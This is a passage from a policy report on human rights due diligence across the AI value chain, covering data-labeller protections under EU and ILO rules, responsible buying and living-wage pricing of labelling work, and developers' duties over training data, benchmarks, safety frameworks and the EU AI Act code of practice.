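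Like the CSDDD, this directive binds companies only through national law, so a labeller in Berlin cannot rely on the presumption of employment against a platform until Germany transposes the directive. The EU's Court of Justice can fine states for transposing directives late, and it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a different directive, but the fines do not go to the workers.

Several of the directive's rules would address problems that data workers report. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must provide a private channel through which workers can contact each other, which is valuable for people who work at home and have never met a colleague. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or to predict whether workers will organise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping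 new directive* (2026) reports that platforms must declare work in the country where it takes place, which could give authorities a better idea of how many people do it.

The directive's main limit is where the work is done. Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the rules cover remote micro-tasks and apply to platforms based anywhere, but only if people do the work in the EU. A French platform would not have to follow them for a labeller in Nairobi, though an American platform would for one in Lisbon.

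### The ILO's Convention 193

The International Labour Organization's (ILO's) new treaty on gig work could cover data labellers in Nairobi. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty with binding standards for such work. Delegates adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It binds only countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally enter into force a year after the second ratification, so this one should not take effect before mid-2027.

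In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) considers the coverage of self-employed workers central to the treaty's significance. States may adapt some protections to a worker's status but cannot entirely exclude the self-employed from health and safety rules. The convention also covers intermediaries in a subcontracting chain and limits a platform's ability to avoid a country's rules by choosing another country's law in its contract. WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* names data work for AI as one of the kinds of work the treaty recognises.

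De Stefano helped the workers' side during the negotiations, and employers will probably argue for narrower readings. One likely dispute is over the right to stop work in the face of "imminent and serious danger", which De Stefano thinks could protect an online worker from continued exposure to harmful content. But the phrase fits a courier in a storm better than a moderator whose health declines over months, and an employer could argue that no single video was an imminent danger.

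The treaty also leaves a lot to national governments. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* notes that the treaty does not require any particular employment status or prohibit self-employment. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* says the treaty does not settle the debates about pay and social protection. A country could therefore ratify it and labellers there could still earn very little.

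Both sets of rules apply to platforms, but most of the evidence on trauma comes from moderators in outsourcing offices. An outsourcing firm that uses software to assign every item and score every worker might meet the definition of a platform, but it would argue that it is an ordinary employer selling a service to a client. Until a court or legislature decides, a moderator in a Nairobi office has to rely mainly on Kenyan employment law.

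## Buying data work responsibly

Suppose Larkfield needs someone to label 100,000 messages from benefit claimants by topic and urgency. Some of the messages describe violence or suicide. Few laws protect the workers who will read them, so the work's effect on those workers will depend largely on Larkfield's contract terms, the price it pays and the checks it makes.

Two voluntary standards apply to buying data work. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, advises buyers on how to run a data project. Fairwork sets minimum standards for how vendors treat their workers. Larkfield can write parts of both into its contracts.

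### Tracing the vendors

Larkfield first needs a list of everyone who supplies it with labelled data, and its purchasing department may not have one. According to Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights*, companies spread the decisions that affect data workers across several teams. An engineer can also hire labellers on a freelance marketplace without telling anyone. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes Tinkogroup, a small data firm that finds clients on Upwork and Fiverr. It is legally based in Estonia, but most of its roughly 55 contractors live in Ukraine, so the address on an invoice may not show which country's wages and labour law to check.

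Larkfield should then ask each vendor for its subcontractors' legal names, countries, worker numbers and contract types. Sama, for example, engages about 1% of its workforce through a provider in India. Fairwork (2025) did not examine that provider when it assessed Sama, so a buyer relying on that assessment would know nothing about those workers. The contract should require Larkfield's consent before a vendor subcontracts work, and apply the same terms to the subcontractor.

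### Agreeing the terms before the price

Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) lists questions to ask when choosing a vendor, negotiating the contract, running the project and reviewing it. ("Data enrichment" is its term for data work.) A buyer should ask whether the vendor ever withholds wages, how many workers left in the past year and why, and who pays for wellbeing measures. The 2024 text was a draft for comment, and Partnership on AI has since finalised it.

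Protections for labellers affect cost and deadline, so Larkfield should settle them before it asks for a quote. Suppose eight labellers could finish the order in eight weeks, and 400 hours of the work involves messages about violence or suicide. If nobody may spend more than an hour a day on such messages, the order will take ten weeks unless the vendor adds two people. The one-hour limit is only an example, because nobody has established a safe amount.

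Fairwork's principles require vendors to warn workers about disturbing content before they accept a job. During its assessment, Tinkogroup adopted a policy that goes further, with risk labels on tasks, exposure limits, rotation, breaks, psychological support and a right to refuse. The policy is a good model for a contract, but it is too new for anyone to know whether managers follow it.

Fairwork (2025) found that moderators at the Philippine centre of Appen, an Australian data company, get ten extra days of paid leave, regular mental health check-ins and counselling at any hour. They can also blur images, but have to unblur any they can't otherwise judge. Counselling stops two weeks after a worker leaves, whereas UNI Global, an international union federation, recommends continuing it for at least 24 months. Larkfield should pay for the longer period, since a labeller may not fall ill until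 the project is over.

The contract also needs to protect workers who organise. Fairwork asks vendors for a public, written statement that they will recognise and bargain with a union. A policy alone may change little. Fairwork (2023) reported that Sama victimised trade unionists. Sama later adopted a policy on freedom of association, but workers told Fairwork in the follow-up that they were "afraid of losing our jobs". Larkfield should promise in writing that it won't move its order because the labellers have joined a union, since the vendor can't make that promise for it.

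### What a labeller really earns

Effective hourly pay is total pay divided by all the hours the work takes. Suppose a vendor near Manila offers 5 cents a message, and a typical labeller handles 50 messages an hour. The vendor can advertise $2.50 an hour. But her 40-hour week looks like this:

- 30 hours labelling 1,500 messages
- 6 hours looking or waiting for tasks
- 2 hours of instructions and training
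- 1 hour on a qualification test
- 1 hour correcting or disputing rejected work

The vendor pays only for the labels it accepts. If it rejects 5% of a worker's 1,500 labels, she earns 1,425 × $0.05 = $71.25. Over 40 hours, this comes to $1.78 an hour, 29% less than the advertised rate.

Unpaid time on this scale is realistic. Outsource Accelerator reports that Fairwork surveyed 752 workers on online platforms in 94 countries and found that they spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid tasks and earned an average of $2.15 an hour. The survey covered online work in general, and Amazon, Upwork and Fiverr dispute the findings.

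### From a living wage to an invoice

Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) tell buyers to start from the local living wage, the amount a worker needs for a basic but decent life. To set the rate per task, the buyer divides the hourly living wage by the number of tasks a worker can complete in an hour, after allowing for instructions, training and review. The buyer finds that number by running a pilot, a small version of the project under the same conditions. The guidelines also tell buyers to match workers to the task, test the instructions, give workers a way to raise problems, and pay for all completed work unless there is obvious abuse or fraud.

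The IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, put the living wage for the region around Appen's centre at ₱1,146 (about $19.64) a day in February 2025. The remaining figures below are illustrative.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Living wage per hour | $19.64 ÷ 8 | $2.46 |
| Messages per hour of labelling | A speed that 80% of pilot workers reach | 40 |
| Messages per hour of all work | 40 × 30 labelling hours ÷ 40 total hours | 30 |
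| Pay per message | $2.46 ÷ 30 | 8.2 cents |
| Pay for the order | 100,000 × 8.2 cents | $8,200 |
| Social insurance and paid leave | 20% of pay | $1,640 |
| Supervision, quality checks, software, premises | | $3,000 |
| Counselling | | $660 |
| Vendor's costs | | $13,500 |
| Invoice with a 25% margin | $13,500 ÷ 0.75 | $18,000 |

If Larkfield set the rate by the median worker's speed of 50 messages an hour, the same method would give 6.6 cents a message, and half the labellers would earn less than a living wage. Partnership on AI's *AI is powered by data enrichment workers* warns against using a simple median for this reason. Even at 8.2 cents, the slowest fifth earn less than a living wage, so the vendor should top up their pay.

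At the original 5-cent rate and without counselling, the invoice would have been about $12,000, so decent terms cost Larkfield another $6,000. About $1,500 of that is extra margin, because the vendor takes a percentage of a larger sum. Larkfield could avoid this by agreeing a fixed fee. If the whole project costs $600,000, labelling rises from 2% to 3% of the budget. But if labelling made up 40% of a budget, the same 50% increase in its price would add 20% to the total cost.

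### Which living wage?

Vendors can meet a living wage clause by choosing a low benchmark, so the contract should name the source and the method. In August 2025, Sama raised its minimum pay in Kenya to 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month. Sama said it followed the Anker method, a widely used way to calculate living wages, but Fairwork found that it had left dependants out of the food costs. A minimum wage clause offers even less protection. Tinkogroup's workers earn an average of about 17,000 hryvnias a month, almost twice Ukraine's minimum wage, but Fairwork still judged this to be below a living wage.

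Appen's case is harder. It pays ₱743 a day including allowances, 65% of IBON's figure. Appen argued that the figure should apply to a family's combined income. IBON advised Fairwork (2025) to apply it to each worker, because nobody could estimate how many people earn wages in each household. The objection has some merit, since many living wage methods assume more than one earner. With 1.5 earners per household, the benchmark would drop to ₱764, and Appen would pass if its compulsory thirteenth month of pay were counted. However, only 5% of the Appen workers Fairwork surveyed said they never worried about covering their living costs, so a cautious buyer should use IBON's full figure.

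### What Fairwork's assessments found

Fairwork awards up to two points for each of five principles, and a company can earn the second point only if it has the first. The scores below come from its three assessments of Sama and Appen.

| Principle | First point | Second point | Sama 2023 | Sama 2025 | Appen 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Minimum wage | Living wage | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions | Safe work | Paid leave and a safety net | 2 | 1 | 0 |
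| Contracts | Clear terms that last as long as the project | Secure employment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Management | Fair treatment | Fair use of data, with appeals | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Representation | Freedom to organise | A role in governance or a recognised union | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Sama's fall from 5 to 3 may reflect stricter scoring rather than worse conditions. Fairwork gave credit for promises in 2023 but counted only what it could confirm in 2025, when it found too little evidence for seven of Sama's 24 earlier commitments. It also found some improvements, such as contracts that last as long as the client's project.

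Comparing Sama with Appen is also difficult. Appen let Fairwork's researchers visit and helped publicise a survey, which 129 of about 1,400 workers answered. Sama refused both a site visit and a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. Those workers may have had more complaints than most. A buyer should still treat a refusal of access as a warning.

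Vendors change policies quickly under scrutiny. Appen and Tinkogroup each made 15 changes during their assessments, and Sama made or promised 22. Seven of these were unconfirmed commitments, so a buyer should check again several months later.

### Who has adopted the standards

DeepMind helped to develop Partnership on AI's guidelines and has adopted them across the organisation, which shows that a large developer can work with them. Pay records from DeepMind's vendors would be needed to show whether labellers earned more as a result. Partnership on AI also says that the OECD drew on the guidelines for its AI guidance. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* describes a new industry group on data workers' rights, run by the consultancy BSR.

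Fairwork, which scores vendors, now also certifies buyers. The first level, which lasts 12 months, requires independent checks and a binding plan to fix problems. The second requires proof that the company has fixed them. Fairwork will not certify a project if a supplier denies access or obstructs contact with workers. Its certification page does not list any company that has reached either level.

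Certification has limits that people who see the badge may miss. It normally covers one project, so a developer could certify a well-run labelling contract and leave out a worse one. The buyer also pays for the assessment. According to Fairwork's *Certification FAQs*, a company that wants only an audit can keep the result private.

### Checking conditions

Larkfield could check its vendor in four ways, each with different weaknesses.

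| Method | Secrecy clauses | Subcontracting | Sudden contract endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's records | Vendor shares only summaries | Vendor lacks the subcontractor's payslips | Records disappear or become hard to reach |
| Interviews without managers | Workers fear a lawsuit | Vendor's staff list omits the subcontractor's workers | People hoping for renewal stay quiet, and those who left are hard to find |
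| Union agreement | Members can't share targets or pay with organisers | Agreement may bind only the main vendor | Members lose their jobs and the union its presence |
| Data access requests | Workers fear using what they obtain | Workers may not know who holds their data | Firms close accounts and delete files |

A buyer can most easily start with records, but needs to know what they measure. Some projects at Appen count only "tool time", the time a worker spends actively submitting tasks, and treat two minutes without activity as idle. One worker said that colleagues click her mouse while she goes to the toilet. If a worker spends nine hours at a desk to log eight hours of tool time, hourly pay calculated from the log will be an eighth too high. Workers at Sama said that compulsory meetings, corrections and wellness sessions could go unpaid. Sama then changed its policy to pay for them.

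Larkfield can copy Fairwork's precautions for interviews. Fairwork recruits through unions and worker groups where possible, pays participants more than the local living wage for their time and keeps their names confidential. At Appen, it asked for personal contact details and excluded work email addresses.

A union agreement provides the most continuous check, because members see the work every day, while a buyer may visit once a year. Neither Sama nor Appen has recognised a union in this way. Appen's monthly forum with elected leaders helps workers raise problems, but it can't bargain over pay as a union would.

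Larkfield can remove some of these obstacles when it signs the contract. The secrecy clause should protect claimants' messages and Larkfield's unreleased products, and state that workers may discuss pay, hours and health with anyone. The vendor should also give each worker copies of everything she signs and keep pay and task records for several years.

### Using data protection law as an audit

PersonalData.IO and the African moderators' union have published the results of their access requests. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, describe how five former moderators used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to request their records. Three had worked for Teleperformance in Kenya and two for Sama in Nigeria, and all five took part as co-researchers. They worked in six steps:

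1. Each worker looked up the company's privacy policy, data protection officer and request procedure.
2. The workers documented the process and wrote tutorials for others.
3. They listed the data that they knew the company had collected about them.
4. They asked the company to confirm that it held their data, then sent a detailed request.
5. They followed up as many as three times when the answer was incomplete.
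6. A sociologist analysed the files with each worker separately, and the group then compared the results.

The process took from November 2024 to March 2025. Both companies first argued that Kenyan law applied instead of the GDPR, but at least partly conceded when the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. Sama sent detailed files, but one worker's file lacked payslips and a page of the secrecy agreement. Teleperformance sent much less. It directed one worker to a broken link and the others to payslips they could not download. It also acknowledged that it deletes records such as performance reviews and attendance 12 or 20 months after a worker leaves.

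Four of the five obtained a contract or appointment letter. Teleperformance had hired two of them as customer service representatives, although they also moderated content. A moderator with such a contract could struggle to prove that the job caused her trauma. Sama renewed one of its contracts for a single week. Its contracts also allowed extra work without extra pay. Fairwork supports this account, separately reporting that the company has since removed similar wording from its templates.

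Sama's secrecy agreement covered information about employees and the company's operations, lasted five years after the job ended and let the company seek court orders against workers. Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that the agreement prevents workers from discussing their own conditions. A court might refuse to enforce it that far, but a worker who can't afford a lawyer is unlikely to learn whether it would.

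Five people can't show how common any of this is, and Tighanimine and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. Its legal basis is also less certain than they suggest. They argue that the GDPR applies whenever data flows into or out of the EU, but under its text, coverage depends mainly on whether a company processes the data as part of an EU office's activities. That is easier to argue for Teleperformance, headquartered in Paris, than for Sama, which has offices in the Netherlands. No court ruled on the question here. Larkfield could avoid the question by requiring its vendor to answer such requests wherever the worker lives.

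### Responding to problems and leaving

Partnership on AI advises buyers to track how long tasks take throughout a project and adjust pay. Suppose that after 40,000 messages Larkfield finds that labellers complete 25 an hour across all their work, instead of the 30 it estimated. At 8.2 cents a message, they earn $2.05 an hour. Larkfield should raise the rate to 9.84 cents and pay another 1.64 cents for each message already labelled, or $656 in total. It would make little sense to blame the vendor, because the mistake was in Larkfield's own estimate.

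If workers report that a supervisor threatens them, Larkfield should ask for an independent investigation and protect the workers' identities. If the vendor has hidden a subcontractor, Larkfield should pause new orders while it checks conditions there, but keep paying for work already under way.

Even an ordinary end to a project can leave workers without income. Appen puts workers on unpaid "mandatory time off" when a client withdraws or sends less work. Managers say this usually lasts no longer than a week, but one worker told Fairwork it had lasted months. Sama's workers call the unpaid wait between contracts "the bench". Tighanimine and colleagues cite a report that Scale AI left Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them.

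Larkfield can plan for this in the original contract. Four weeks' notice pay at the living wage for its eight labellers would cost about $3,150. Larkfield could also withhold the vendor's $4,500 margin until the vendor proves that everyone has received their final wages, while paying the wage portion on time. If Larkfield leaves because of abuse, it should keep funding the workers' counselling.

### Do higher standards drive work away?

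Vendors and governments worry that demands from buyers or unions will push work to cheaper places. The fear is reasonable because a company can move labelling tasks abroad far more easily than a factory. GIZ reports that Meta moved its moderation to Ghana after moderators in Kenya organised, leaving more than 180 workers without recourse. The timing supports the fear but doesn't prove Meta's motive. Governments may also weaken protection to attract the work, as the Kenyan bill on companies' liability for subcontractors would. Fairwork reported in December 2025 that the bill was still before Parliament.

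Evidence from other industries is more encouraging. The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied Indonesian factories that anti-sweatshop campaigns had targeted in the 1990s. They found substantial wage increases and no significant loss of jobs, although smaller plants became more likely to close. Data work may respond differently because it needs little equipment. Sama raised minimum pay in Kampala by about 5% in August 2025 and no longer operates there, but Fairwork does not link the two, and such a small rise is unlikely to explain a closure.

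Partnership on AI's formula still leaves buyers with an incentive to move work, because the living wage is lower in cheaper places. Larkfield could pay a living wage in Manila this year and a lower one elsewhere next year without breaking the guideline. Longer contracts or a promise not to move work to save on wages would protect labellers better. GIZ recommends that governments in the same region agree on minimum standards, which would make it harder for buyers to use one country's lower standards to push down another's.

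### Should buyers publish their vendors?

GIZ wants laws that would make AI companies publish their vendor lists, pay figures and workers' exposure to harmful content. Partnership on AI's *Protecting AI's Essential Workers* calls for companies to publish voluntary reports on how they buy data work. With a public vendor list, a labeller could find out whose model she is training, and a union could see which buyer to approach when a vendor ignores the union.

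Companies can object that such a list would reveal their plans to competitors and help people steal data or bribe labellers. This is a good reason to withhold project names, the addresses of home workers and details of unreleased models. It is a weaker reason to hide the vendors' names, since some vendors already advertise their clients. Appen, for example, lists Amazon, Salesforce and Nvidia. A company could also publish its list six months late, which would protect most commercial plans.

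Larkfield should publish its subcontractors as well as its main vendor, because the workers who are hardest to find would otherwise be left out. For each, it should give the country, the approximate number of workers, the lowest effective hourly pay and the living wage benchmark it used. Figures for small teams may need to be broader so that nobody can identify individual workers.

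## Model developers

Even if Larkfield pays its labellers fairly, its chatbot may be unsafe for its users or unfair to the people whose data trained it. Both risks depend partly on another company. Suppose Larkfield built the chatbot on a model from Tessaro, an invented developer with 20,000 business customers. The model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many different tasks. Tessaro has to examine its data vendors, as Larkfield did. It also has to consider the people whose writing, pictures and personal details went into the model, and the people the model's outputs could harm, including some who never use it, such as a woman whose former partner uses it to make fake sexual images of her.

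### The people in the training data

Developers train general-purpose models largely on material copied from the public internet, and most of the people who made it never agreed to this. Someone who posts about her illness on a patients' forum does not expect a commercial model to repeat it to strangers. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 passages of memorised training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and some contained names and contact details.

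The OECD recommends checking for privacy risks in the dataset, in the model, and in what outsiders can infer by querying the model. If a developer trains a model on a clinic's records, an attacker who can tell that a person's record was in the data learns that she was a patient, even if the model never reveals her diagnosis. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) adds that models can infer sensitive characteristics from scattered details. A developer can therefore harm the privacy of people whose diagnosis, religion or sexuality appears nowhere in its data.

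Human rights law also protects authors' moral and material interests in their work. In the EU, a company may copy works it can lawfully access to train a model, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. The copyright commitment in the European Commission's *AI Act Documents* calls for developers to adopt a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. This opt-out system is much weaker than requiring consent, because an illustrator who has never heard of the rule won't have reserved the right.

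BSR goes further and says people should receive compensation when suppliers turn their data into datasets. Paying everyone would be difficult, since $100 million shared among 50 million authors comes to $2 each. Developers pay some large publishers. BSR names Shutterstock, Vox Media and the Associated Press among OpenAI's data partners, but a deal with a publisher doesn't guarantee the writers get anything. Consent is much easier to get from a developer's own users. Tessaro can tell its users before they type that it may train on their conversations, and let them refuse without losing the service.

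These checks should come before training, because retraining a model is expensive. However, BSR warns that removing all toxic language from the data may make a model worse at recognising it later. This is a reason to keep some insults, but not personal information such as home addresses.

### Too many uses to assess one by one

If one person at Tessaro spent one working day on each business customer, covering them all would take about 90 years and would still leave out private users, who ask the model about anything.

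BSR proposes dividing the work among the companies in the chain. It argues that developers may not be able to deal with every risk in the model itself, because they rarely know how it will be used and because content that is harmful in one setting may be acceptable in another. A filter that blocks all descriptions of violence might suit a school but would block material a war crimes lawyer needs. However, BSR notes that the small companies closest to users often lack the money and skills to find and fix problems, so developers can't leave everything to them.

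How far the developer can pass on the work depends on where the harm starts. In the case of the benefits chatbot:

| Harm | Where it starts | Who can best prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reveals a stranger's medical details | Training data | Tessaro |
| It makes more mistakes with people who write in a second language | Training data; Larkfield's adaptation | Tessaro and Larkfield |
| It encourages a claimant in distress to attempt suicide | The model's behaviour; Larkfield's safeguards | Tessaro and Larkfield |
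| It gives last year's income limit | The benefit rules connected to the chatbot | Larkfield and the city |
| Staff stop a payment without checking its answer | The city's procedures | The city |

Leaked personal details, mistakes in a second language and dangerous answers about suicide could recur in thousands of products. Tessaro can test for these problems without knowing who its customers are, so not knowing their plans is a poor excuse for skipping the tests.

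For harms that depend on how the model is used, Tessaro should begin with the riskiest uses, taking foreseeable misuse into account, as the OECD recommends. It could identify these from sales records, incident reports and statistics on what people ask the model. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics without staff having to read them. Tessaro's short list might be benefits advice, hiring, companionship for teenagers and fake sexual images.

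### From ranking harms to changing the product

Tessaro should next work out who could be harmed in each use. BSR looks for four sources of vulnerability: discriminatory laws, social prejudice, circumstances such as poverty, and a need to stay hidden. An undocumented migrant might want to ask the chatbot about emergency housing but fear that the city will see her question. Complaints data would not reveal this problem, because she is unlikely to complain.

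Tessaro can then rank the harms by severity, as Larkfield did, but only within uses it has defined. BSR's own assessment, for example, covers the whole generative AI industry, so BSR found that the number of people affected is almost always large, that the gravity of a harm and the chance of repairing it vary with the context, and that estimating likelihood would not be very informative. A developer can use an assessment that broad to identify which rights to consider, but not to decide which problem to fix first.

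BSR consulted academics, campaign groups and companies, and drew on its earlier assessments. That is reasonable for a study of an industry, but for benefits advice Tessaro should talk to claimants and welfare advisers. The OECD suggests including some of the people affected in tests. Claimants could ask questions as they normally would, with spelling mistakes and half the facts missing, and would probably find errors that engineers would miss with tidier questions.

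Protecting one right can restrict another. If Tessaro made its model refuse every message that mentions suicide, a widow whose husband killed himself couldn't use it to find out whether she qualifies for a bereavement payment. BSR calls its method for such conflicts "counterbalancing". A company using it checks whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it discriminates, and whether a milder one would work. Tessaro might decide to let the model answer factual questions, block encouragement of suicide and instructions for it, and offer a crisis line number.

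The OECD and BSR seem to disagree about whether companies may take a model's benefits into account when they address its harms. The OECD tells companies to consider weighing the benefits of an AI system when they choose a safeguard. BSR, following the UN Guiding Principles, says that benefits cannot offset harm or justify refusing to address it. The two positions are compatible if benefits affect only which safeguard a company chooses. The widow's need for information, for example, is a good reason to choose a narrow filter over a broad one, but it doesn't justify having no filter.

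### Conditions of use, release and monitoring

Tessaro's contracts can prohibit some uses, such as stopping someone's benefits without human review, but a prohibition does little unless Tessaro also looks for breaches. BSR suggests that developers also write instructions for building safely on their models and consider making them a condition of the contract. The OECD also suggests limiting how many answers a customer can generate, restricting certain features, and refusing customers who are likely to misuse the model.

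BSR and the OECD recommend gradual release. Tessaro might start with 50 customers and study their incident reports for two months before opening the model to everyone. It needs stronger evidence of safety before it lets people download the model, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. The OECD also suggests that a developer that is unsure it can make a large model safe could train a smaller or weaker one. If severe harm is occurring or imminent, the developer should stop deployment until it can manage the risk.

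Monitoring often fails because developers and their customers stop talking. BSR points out that after the sale, a developer has no commercial need to deal with the companies that build on its model. Larkfield should therefore insist on a named contact at Tessaro and notice of updates. If Tessaro changes how its model answers people in distress, Larkfield's old safety tests no longer apply to the product claimants are using.

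### Can a benchmark measure a risk to human rights?

Developers routinely score their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) adapts the UN Guiding Principles for this kind of testing. An evaluator chooses a task in a real setting, measures how often and how badly a model fails at it, and then judges what the failures mean for particular rights. The measurements don't cover whether anyone can repair the harm, because that depends on who uses the model. For example, an editor might correct a bad headline before publication.

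During a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. For their case study, the team gave five models news articles about the claim and asked for headlines, using 12 versions of the instruction. Of the headlines, 53.3% said that the claim was false, 28.2% implied that it was false and 18.5% did neither. The share that did neither ranged from 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick.

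The differences between models are less certain than they look. The team labelled most headlines with a keyword method that matched human judgement 79% of the time. It also counted one headline as a failure although it did not repeat the claim. That headline reported that the mayor of Findlay, Ohio, said the city was managing its growing Haitian population.

Among headlines that failed to correct the claim, 72.8% of Claude's referred to Haitians, compared with 51.9% of GPT-4o's. Raman and colleagues see this as a sign that Claude's failures pose a wider risk to the group. But Claude failed less often, so headlines that both failed to correct the claim and referred to Haitians make up about 10% of all those it wrote. GPT-4o's failure rate was somewhere between Claude's and Llama's, which puts its share between 7% and 13%, so either model could have the higher share.

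Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, even though the models significantly strengthened an article's political slant in only 3% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. The rating must therefore rest mainly on how often the headlines mentioned ethnicity. No readers took part, so the study cannot show whether the headlines changed anyone's beliefs. The team accepts that its measures may not transfer to other fields, such as healthcare, and says that metrics alone do not establish a risk to human rights.

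*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that tests whether models can reason about human rights law. Its pilot covers only the right to water. In one scenario, a state has neglected the pipes in a poor settlement, and residents pay high prices for unsafe water. The models had to identify the kind of violation, choose the treaty article that applies, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies.

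| Model | Overall | Choosing the rule | Ranking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 57.7% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 71.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.8% | 77.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 33.9% | 49.4% | 2.5% |

The pilot is too small and its marking too uncertain to rank the top three models. Human rights experts had not reviewed three of the nine scenarios. When two people marked the same 40 sets of proposed remedies as good or not, they agreed barely more often than by chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The remedy scores, which count towards the overall result, are therefore close to meaningless.

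A model could get a perfect score on this benchmark and still reveal someone's medical history. The results matter more to a company that wants to use AI in its own due diligence, which the OECD suggests for tasks such as scanning supplier data. None of these models was reliable enough to decide alone whether a supplier had violated someone's rights, though newer models may do better.

### From a test score to people harmed

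Benchmarks are useful for comparing two versions of a model and catching problems before release. Estimating harm to people also requires knowing how many people use the model, who they are and what they do with its answers.

Suppose Tessaro runs 1,000 test conversations with simulated users in suicidal distress, and the model never gives a dangerous answer. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (with 95% confidence), because the upper limit after a test with no failures is roughly three divided by the number of conversations. If 100,000 people in such distress talked to the model in a year, up to 300 could get a dangerous answer. The test can't show how many of them would act on it, or whether the simulated users resembled real people. Tessaro therefore also needs incident reports and advice from people who work with suicidal patients.

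### How laboratories' safety frameworks differ

Leading AI laboratories publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also concentrate on dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research.

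| | Human rights due diligence | Laboratories' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Harm to anyone's rights, the most severe first | A few catastrophic risks |
| Where they look | Suppliers, own operations, customers | The model and the security of its files |
| Who is consulted | Affected people or their representatives | Technical experts, outside testers, sometimes governments |
| What triggers action | Severity, and the company's part in the harm | The model reaching a set level of capability |
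| Remedy | Expected if the company caused or contributed to the harm | None for people who are harmed |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes harms on the scale of a labeller's trauma, a leaked diagnosis or one person's suicide. The laboratories address some of these harms outside their frameworks, for instance in their usage policies and in the safety reports they publish with new models.

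One strength of the frameworks is that they commit a company in advance to certain safeguards once a model passes a threshold, while the UN Guiding Principles leave the company to judge each case. Tessaro could apply the same idea to rights by deciding before testing that it will not release a model that makes more than twice as many mistakes in Spanish as in English. Nobody could then move the limit when the launch date is near.

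A developer needs both a safety framework and human rights due diligence. The UN tells companies to put severe and irreversible harms first even when they are unlikely, so a human rights assessment of any model that might help to cause an engineered pandemic should cover that risk. But a developer may meet every requirement of its safety framework without speaking to a data worker or a benefit claimant.

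### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. None of the duties requires a developer to assess harm to fundamental rights, the EU's term for human rights protected by its law.

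Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was written on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Larkfield would not be one of them, since adapting Tessaro's model normally takes far too little computing power for Larkfield to count as the provider of a new model.

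The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model, a company that signs the chapter must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The code recognises the importance of involving civil society, but the main process looks much more like an AI lab's safety framework than a human rights assessment.

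Campaigners fought over how the code should treat fundamental rights. The third draft, in March 2025, moved them to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, an Australian law firm's summary, reports the drafters' reason: developers do not know all the ways others will use their models, so the companies that build the applications should answer for them. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the act itself gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. (CDT is the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.)

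The dispute is over the act's definition, which covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The drafters read this as excluding risks that weaker models also pose, which would exclude discrimination. EU lawmakers argued in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that once a model counts as systemic because of its capabilities or reach, its developer must assess its effects on fundamental rights, with no further limits on which effects count. The drafters' reading fits the word "specific" better, but it makes the act's own examples hard to explain. A court may eventually have to decide between the two readings.

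The final code is a compromise. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies must draw on a list of risk types that includes fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks. But Gilbert + Tobin notes that the code names only four specific risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer must therefore consider discrimination, for example, but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk.

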